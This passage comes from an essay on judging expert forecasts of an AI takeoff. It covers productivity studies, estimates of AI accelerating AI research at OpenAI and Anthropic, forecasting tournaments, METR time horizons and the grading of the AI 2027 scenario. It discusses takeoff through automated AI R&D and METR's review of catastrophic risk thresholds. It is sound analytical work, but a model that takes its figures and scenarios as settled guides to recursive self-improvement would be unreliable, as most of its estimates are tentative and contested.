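With 16 people, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, and the result applied only to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who already knew their code very well. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is the more lasting finding. They had quick feedback, since they finished each task within hours and knew exactly how it had gone, but they never saw the same task done the other way. Without that comparison, they could have gone on for years without discovering that they were wrong, and the experience would have made them more confident.

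METR's later findings went the other way. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) covered a follow-up trial with about 40 developers. By the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), new data showed that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, so a 100-minute task would take 83 to 96 minutes. METR thought these speedup estimates were too low, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. As AI tools become more useful, fewer people will work without them, and the comparison that could correct everyone's impressions will disappear.

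Companies therefore often resort to asking their staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A survey may still reveal a trend. Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, and if they exaggerated by the same proportion throughout, the true figure also more than tripled. But nobody has checked whether the exaggeration stayed constant, and employees could have become more enthusiastic as the tools improved.

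### Hinton on neural networks and radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's career shows that someone can be right about a technology for decades and still be wrong about its effect on a profession. As a student in the 1970s, he already believed that machines could learn with networks of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, while most AI researchers preferred rules written by hand. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised a method for training such networks, and in 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems build on this work.

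In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Steve Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and that they used AI widely. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

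That is a fair description of fractionated expertise. Hinton had spent more than 40 years finding out what neural networks could learn, and software did come to match radiologists at spotting particular things in scans. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. Hinton had no comparable experience of hospitals, yet he was no less confident when he made predictions about them.

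Hinton's long faith in neural networks is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Other researchers of his generation were just as sure of other methods, and the public hears more about the one who turned out to be right. Hinton ran experiments the whole time, so his success was hardly luck alone. But his belief gave no reliable indication of when neural networks would succeed. They took about 40 years, and someone who heard him in 1975 and expected results by 1985 would have been disappointed. A takeoff forecast is mainly about speed, and speed is what Hinton got wrong in his prediction about radiologists.

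### The reply that a takeoff is now visible

One premise of the argument so far is that nobody has observed a takeoff. Many people in the field would reply that this is out of date. They think that AI systems have started to do AI research, that companies are measuring how much of it the systems do, and that the people who watch those measurements are seeing the early part of a takeoff.

They can cite a lot of evidence. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's November update that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI put the March figure at 23%. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings by its own models,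 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures measure how much work AI does, and more work does not translate directly into faster progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the figures. In its September data, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

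METR's assessment of Anthropic came closer to the question, because it estimated the pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team worked for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The team estimated that the pace had doubled, but the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

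A doubling of the overall pace implies a far larger change for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out with a simple model. Let *A* be the rate at which researchers improve their algorithms, *L* the amount of research labour and *C* the computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, then

$$A \propto L^{1/2}\,C^{1/2}.$$

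Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so Cotra assumes that *A* has to rise two- to threefold for overall progress to double. With *C* unchanged, *L* must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate for *L* to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

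The agreement is encouraging but easy to produce, because the model's results are sensitive to the exponent on labour. If the exponent is 0.3, a tenfold rise in labour doubles the improvement of algorithms, and if it is 0.7, the same rise multiplies the improvement by five. A researcher who correctly feels ten times faster can still have no sense of which exponent is right.

#### The break in pretraining loss

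The most dramatic of these measurements comes from OpenAI's pretraining. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in seven months as it did in four years at the old rate.

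Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's matching curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He notes that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write useful code. So loss can give researchers quick, objective feedback on one part of their work, and a fitted curve will probably use that feedback better than anyone's intuition.

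The cause of the break is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model of about March 2026 then delivered the gains from two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on it. A comment added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) raises a similar doubt about Anthropic. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain late. The drop in METR's estimate when other companies are included fits that account, and METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR also saw private evidence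 that pointed to AI as the main cause by October 2026.

If the loss is falling faster because of a backlog of human research, the fall should slow again once the backlog runs out, but if AI is improving AI, the process should continue or accelerate. We may be able to tell which explanation is right with another year of data, but a researcher has to form an intuition today without knowing.

#### Which parts of the loop people have seen

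Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the claim that AI progress will feed on itself into three links. Better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more effective research even if computing power does not grow, and more research has to produce better AI. He thinks recent events show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He thinks they also rule out the strongest version of the view that a lack of computing power would hold back progress, since labour alone seems to have doubled the pace. But a shortage of computing power could still set in later, and he changed his mind only a little about the second link. The third link also looks somewhat stronger to him.

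So the reply is partly right, because dismissing all talk of AI speeding up AI research as speculation ignores data. But the data concern a doubling of the pace of research, and the takeoffs that worry people involve much greater speed-ups and systems far more capable than human experts. Computing power that was sufficient for research at twice the old pace may not be sufficient at ten times the old pace.

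### Whether a few months are enough, and for whom

People learn an intuition by making repeated judgements, but only a handful of major new models have come out since February 2026 for them to judge. Suppose 100 commentators guess four times whether the next model will beat the trend, and each guess is a coin flip. On average, about six of them will be right all four times by chance, and they will seem like experts on takeoff both to others and to themselves.

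Those who follow the subject most closely have repeatedly been surprised in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought in early 2025 that a very fast year was plausible, with time horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) then reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. By November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it thought AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of this size had a probability below 4% under even its most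 aggressive model.

These people state their forecasts clearly, notice when they are wrong and say so, as anyone would have to in order to learn. But they are still finding that their intuitions were wrong. If someone revises their forecasts upwards after each quarter of fast progress and downwards after each slow one, the forecasts may only reflect recent news.

People inside AI companies may be further along in learning to foresee a takeoff. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for a new model put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which was closer than the estimates from Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project. That may reflect better data more than better intuition, since an outsider with the same data might have given the same estimate. The feedback is also ambiguous even for people with inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in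 October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If well-informed people can disagree afterwards about whether a threshold was crossed, they will struggle to learn what it feels like to be approaching one.

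The people most likely to have a trained intuition are probably those who run large training jobs and see every result, including the failures. But this practice can only teach them to predict whether the next model will be good. People who have left the laboratory for a board, a nonprofit or lecturing get much less of it, and intuitions learned on the models of 2020 may no longer apply.

To predict what happens beyond human level, people can only draw on experience from elsewhere, such as the several games in which machines have passed the best humans. In chess, a machine first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and one defeated the world champion nine years later. In Go, AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, and two years later its developers had a version that beat the champion-level one 100 games to none. A forecaster who learned from Go would expect a faster takeoff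 than one who learned from chess. But the speed of a takeoff would depend on AI doing the research that produces its successors, which the programs did not do in either game.

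## How accurate expert expectations about AI have been

Researchers have compared many short-term AI forecasts, such as those of next year's test scores and revenues, with the results, but nobody can score a takeoff forecast until a takeoff happens. Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The size of the error depended on who answered and which questions the researchers chose.

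### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (XPT), in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 of them were experts and 80 were *superforecasters*, people who had forecast very accurately in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

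The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
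| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a probability of 25% happen often, so one such miss would mean little. If the four results had been independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to be wrong about all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

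Even this advantage may come from experts' optimism about their own fields. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists who always expect a lot from their own technology will look accurate only when it advances quickly.

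Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

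Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which helped the mechanical rules and anyone who habitually expects little to happen. So the overall tie between superforecasters and experts doesn't show that superforecasters are as good as experts on AI, where things changed quickly.

### Forecasting the time horizon

In 2025 the institute began the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. Panellists give probabilities for a range of outcomes. The institute publishes each group's median, analyses panellists' written reasons, and repeats some questions to find out how views change.

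In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, then runs each model on every task six times. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

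$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}.$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is larger the faster success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of

$$H_{80} = H \times 4^{-1/b}.$$

If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all the progress the panel had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

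The typical panellist's forecast of 3.4 hours is what one would get by extending the average trend from 2019 to 2025, which may explain why it was wrong. For the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, it has to double about every seven months. That is close to the 2019 to 2025 pace, which Cotra put at a little less than two doublings a year. More recently the horizon had been doubling about every four months, and at that rate it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd, who is also on the panel, forecast 6 hours.

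A programming test gave a similar result. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but the median expert had still expected it to take five years.

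#### Where the measure stands now

On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR published a new version of the measure with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's best-known figures are 50% horizons, so the week may not be comparable with the panel's forecast. But METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it will be about 14 hours at the end of December, four times the expert median. It would also have passed eight hours in early October, which the median superforecaster had expected in 2028 and the median expert in 2030, so here the experts would have been further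 off than the superforecasters.

Individual horizons are uncertain, because METR had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a consistent error in the human times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error wouldn't account for the panel's underestimate, because they underestimated the rate of growth, and the error would also have shifted the 1.5 hours they started from.

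A forecaster's record on this measure also depends on which part of its range the questions cover. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend through the easier range took less insight than foreseeing that it would continue afterwards.

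### Forecasters who already expected rapid progress

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mostly through X and its newsletter. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

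| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
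| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks and had a fair idea of how wrong they might be. Many gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Over seven questions combined, about 77% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was roughly 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was roughly 10% too high.

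The survey, which Epoch AI reviewed together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, was meant to track the kind of future described in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, so about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. These questions suited the respondents, many of whom follow such benchmarks and could extend a published trend. They were less accurate about developments other than benchmark scores. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

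#### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and describes a takeoff that lasts all of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that the world kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75% based on newer data.

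A pace can be turned into a date. If the scenario puts an event *y* years after April 2025 and the world moves at pace *m*, the event comes after

$$\frac{y}{m}\ \text{years}.$$

The scenario's takeoff begins after 1.75 years and ends after 2.75. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from December 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought takeoff would come later than this, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

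They had committed to their predictions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that turned out well, but they still had to choose how to combine them. They averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, then averaged the categories. If they had weighted every prediction equally, the February figure would have been 75% by the mean or 84% by the median. Results also varied a lot between predictions. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, while the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose to 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario.

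This is a good result for a story that many readers had dismissed as extreme, but it covers only the part before the takeoff. A scenario also gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether its authors were over- or underconfident.

#### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Todd compared these groups in October 2026 and found that the superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. The researchers did somewhat better, and the company leaders were the most accurate. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest errors were about mathematics. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard until around 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Most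 forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he erred partly because he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, since he could not tell whether the faster one would last. He says he also paid too little attention to small gains at the bottom of a scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

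Todd's ranking depends heavily on the period he chose. Progress was unusually fast during those 18 months, so people who always predict fast progress would rank highest whether or not they had any insight. He also chose the forecasts afterwards, starting with his own and adding others that people had talked about. Company leaders seldom state probabilities, so someone has to interpret their remarks. Todd's rule of reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" fits past outcomes because he devised it after seeing them. Leaders also have some power to make their predictions come true, unlike superforecasters. The ranking is a reason to stop dismissing what company leaders say as hype, but it is weak evidence that their forecasts will be the closest next time.

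### Testing judgement before the outcome

A listener can't wait for a takeoff to judge an expert's forecast about it, but can check now whether the expert's answers are consistent with each other. If one event can't happen without another, it can't be the more likely of the two. The chance that something happens by 2036 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2026. An expert whose probabilities break rules like these must be wrong somewhere.

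In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. After questions about several particular jobs, it also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2138. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later.

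Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* describes another mismatch. When Grace asked the researchers for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes, they said 2020, but when she asked for the probability that it could do so by 2026, they said 50%. Both answers can be right only if AI had no chance of learning to do it between 2020 and 2026.

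These are medians, so an individual researcher could have been consistent. But people with settled views on when AI will match them would not give such different dates because of a change in wording. Alexander suspects that many had never thought about the question, since they worked on things like computer vision or robot arms, and made up an answer on the spot.

Despite these inconsistencies, the 2016 forecasts looked excellent for several years. In 2023, Alexander graded the survey's 32 milestones as well as he could and found that the researchers had expected six too early and six too late. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. This time, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019. They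 expected five other milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey ended.

Alexander's explanation is that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than estimating a date. In both surveys, they put things that sounded easy about three years away and things that sounded hard about fifty. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had kept giving the same number of years. Someone who always says "six years" will seem prescient if the event happens to come six years later. Anyone who checked only the early results from the 2016 list would have trusted the researchers and missed the warning that comparing their answers with each other would have given.

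Consistency over time is harder to check, because good forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. But they shouldn't be able to predict which way. Today's credence should equal the average of the credences a forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

$$p_{\text{now}} = \sum_i q_i\,p_i.$$

An expert who thinks she is equally likely to give an outcome a probability of 10% or 30% next year should give it 20% now. If she gives it 10% now, she has left out something she already expects to learn. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for a fairly general AI fell by about 20 years after the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, then rose by about 15. It fell sharply in April 2022, when a paper from Google confirmed a trend that many forecasters already believed in. Such large swings on so little news suggest that the earlier dates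 did not reflect a stable judgement, though no single change proves a mistake.

A listener can run a small version of these tests on anyone who offers an unexplained forecast. The listener asks for the date by which the person thinks a development is 50% likely and, some weeks later, how likely they think it is by a given year. Inconsistent answers suggest that the expert's number came from the wording of the question, but consistency proves little, since even someone certain that AI will never achieve much can be consistent.

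### From test scores to a takeoff

An expert's accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks is evidence of their accuracy in forecasting takeoff only if both draw on the same skill. If the two kinds of accuracy have a correlation of *r* across experts, someone who is *z* standard deviations better than average on benchmarks should, on average, be *rz* standard deviations better than average on takeoff. With an *r* of 0.2, an expert in the top 2% on benchmarks would probably be better on takeoff than only about two thirds of other experts. Nobody can measure *r*, because no takeoff has happened yet to check forecasts against.

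The XPT provides some indirect evidence. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The accurate forecasters disagreed about the long term much as the inaccurate ones did. If near-term skill led people towards the truth about these risks, the most accurate participants should have tended towards a particular answer. But the comparison used only 38 questions, most of them unrelated to AI, so it could have missed a moderate connection.

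In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 forecast research-related benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, which may be chance. This makes sense if the two groups disagree less about next year's scores than about what the scores mean. Erdil, for instance, can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still think full automation is far off because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to it, and checking his benchmark forecasts would not test that belief.

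The gap between benchmarks and real work is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the two companies' horizons as about 16 and nine minutes. Some of this gap may be misleading, since employees may give an AI tasks that nobody could complete, while every benchmark task has a solution. But METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs. Its November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered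 none of them useful. Every model was clearly below METR's standard on this task a year earlier, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now come close to it.

A forecaster could predict the time horizon to the hour and still be wrong about when AI will be able to choose a good research direction, which matters more for a takeoff. Revenue has grown faster than even the enthusiasts expected, and because customers pay for real work, this is evidence that AI has improved at more than tests. But it is weak evidence about how much AI will speed up AI research.

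LEAP's panellists seem to see only a weak connection between recent surprises and the distant future. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. AI exceeded many of their forecasts between the two surveys, yet the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

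The next large batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and some of them bear more directly on takeoff than any benchmark does. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been more accurate, though both groups thought it very unlikely.

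## Forecasts that rest on information the expert cannot share

When an employee of an AI company gives a date and declines to explain it, she may be relying on information she can't share rather than on intuition. Suppose she has watched an unreleased model finish a week-long research project, and her contract forbids her to say so. Her forecast is then partly based on what she saw. Most people who had seen the same thing would have shortened their timelines too, so whether she has had years of practice with quick feedback matters less than whether she would have given the same date if she had seen nothing.

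Her information has limits even if she is honest. She knows what her company's best model can do now, but she still has to judge how long the remaining steps will take, and AI researchers have not shown much skill at judging this. Her advantage also shrinks the further ahead she forecasts. She may learn some things a few months before outsiders do, but that hardly helps her forecast 2035 better than they can.

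### Statements that cost nothing

Her forecast may also serve her company, since a company that seems close to a breakthrough can raise money and hire more easily. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that cost the speaker nothing and the listener can't check. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when a hiker tells a companion which path leads to the hut. It becomes less informative as their interests diverge.

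Suppose a listener wonders whether a company is close to some result. Let *a* be the chance that its chief executive says "we are close" if this is true, and *b* the chance that he says so if it is false. Once he has said it, the odds that the company is close are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

Suppose *a* is 90% and the listener's credence was 10% before he spoke. She should move to 67% if *b* is 5%, but only to 14% if *b* is 60%. If *b* is also 90%, she should not move, because he was equally likely to say the same thing either way.

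*b* can be high even if the chief executive is not lying. A large company has many team leaders, and the most excited are the most likely to impress their boss or talk to a journalist. If each of 20 leaders independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly believing that a breakthrough is near, the chance that at least one of them believes it is 88%.

Always assuming that AI companies exaggerate their speed would be a mistake. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and companies sometimes have reasons to sound slow, since fast progress can bring in regulators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a fuller private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that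 exceeding two seemed plausible. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, on the assumption that AI companies exaggerate, would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

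### What makes such a statement more believable

A statement becomes more informative if the speaker loses something when it turns out to be false. Suppose he gains *B* by making it and later loses *L* if it was wrong. If he privately thinks it has a probability *p* of being true, making it pays only when *B* is larger than his expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{B}{L}.$$

If the loss would be four times the gain, a speaker has a reason to make the statement only if they are more than 75% confident in it. If the loss is no larger than the gain, even a speaker who is nearly sure the statement is false has a reason to make it.

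A bet creates such a loss. Someone who stakes $3,000 to win $1,000 expects to profit only if he thinks he has more than a 75% chance of winning. But the stake has to be large compared with whatever else he gains by being believed, and $3,000 is negligible to a chief executive who is about to raise billions. Someone who expects a takeover also has no use for winnings he would collect afterwards, but he could bet on something that should happen earlier, such as a model completing a particular kind of research project by June.

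An expert's concern for their reputation can also give people reason to trust a forecast based on private information, if the forecast is precise enough to be proved wrong and people remember it. "We will finish within 18 months" can be checked on a known date, while "we are close" can be defended for a decade. An executive who makes dozens of predictions a year may still lose little credibility when one fails, particularly if his investors care more about the next product than about old interviews.

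Sometimes making a statement immediately harms the speaker's own interests. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI systems were increasingly doing the work of creating their successors, and he asked AI companies to slow down. A slowdown would cost Anthropic revenue, which makes the warning more believable than a boast. But if Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt it less than it hurt them, and calling one's product dangerously powerful is also a way of saying it is powerful. The listener therefore has to work out what the speaker would gain overall, which is often hard from outside.

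The expert's motives matter less if someone without a stake in the answer has seen the evidence and agrees. This kind of check works best when the outsider chooses what to look at and is free to publish a disagreement.

### Hassabis and the Millennium Prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" another, within "a year or year and a half". Later press coverage suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, for instance by making a fluid infinitely fast. He gave a timeframe but no evidence that outsiders could check. In June the Clay Institute's president said that AI was still "very far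 away" from contributing anything serious to any of the problems.

Two months later, LEAP's panel of experts and superforecasters had to weigh these statements when estimating the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The table compares the median expert's answers, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), with those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel. Mayland explained his reasoning in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

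| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Hassabis and treated his statement as concrete evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed what companies say. So part of the disagreement was about deference, although some optimists may have cited Hassabis only because he agreed with them.

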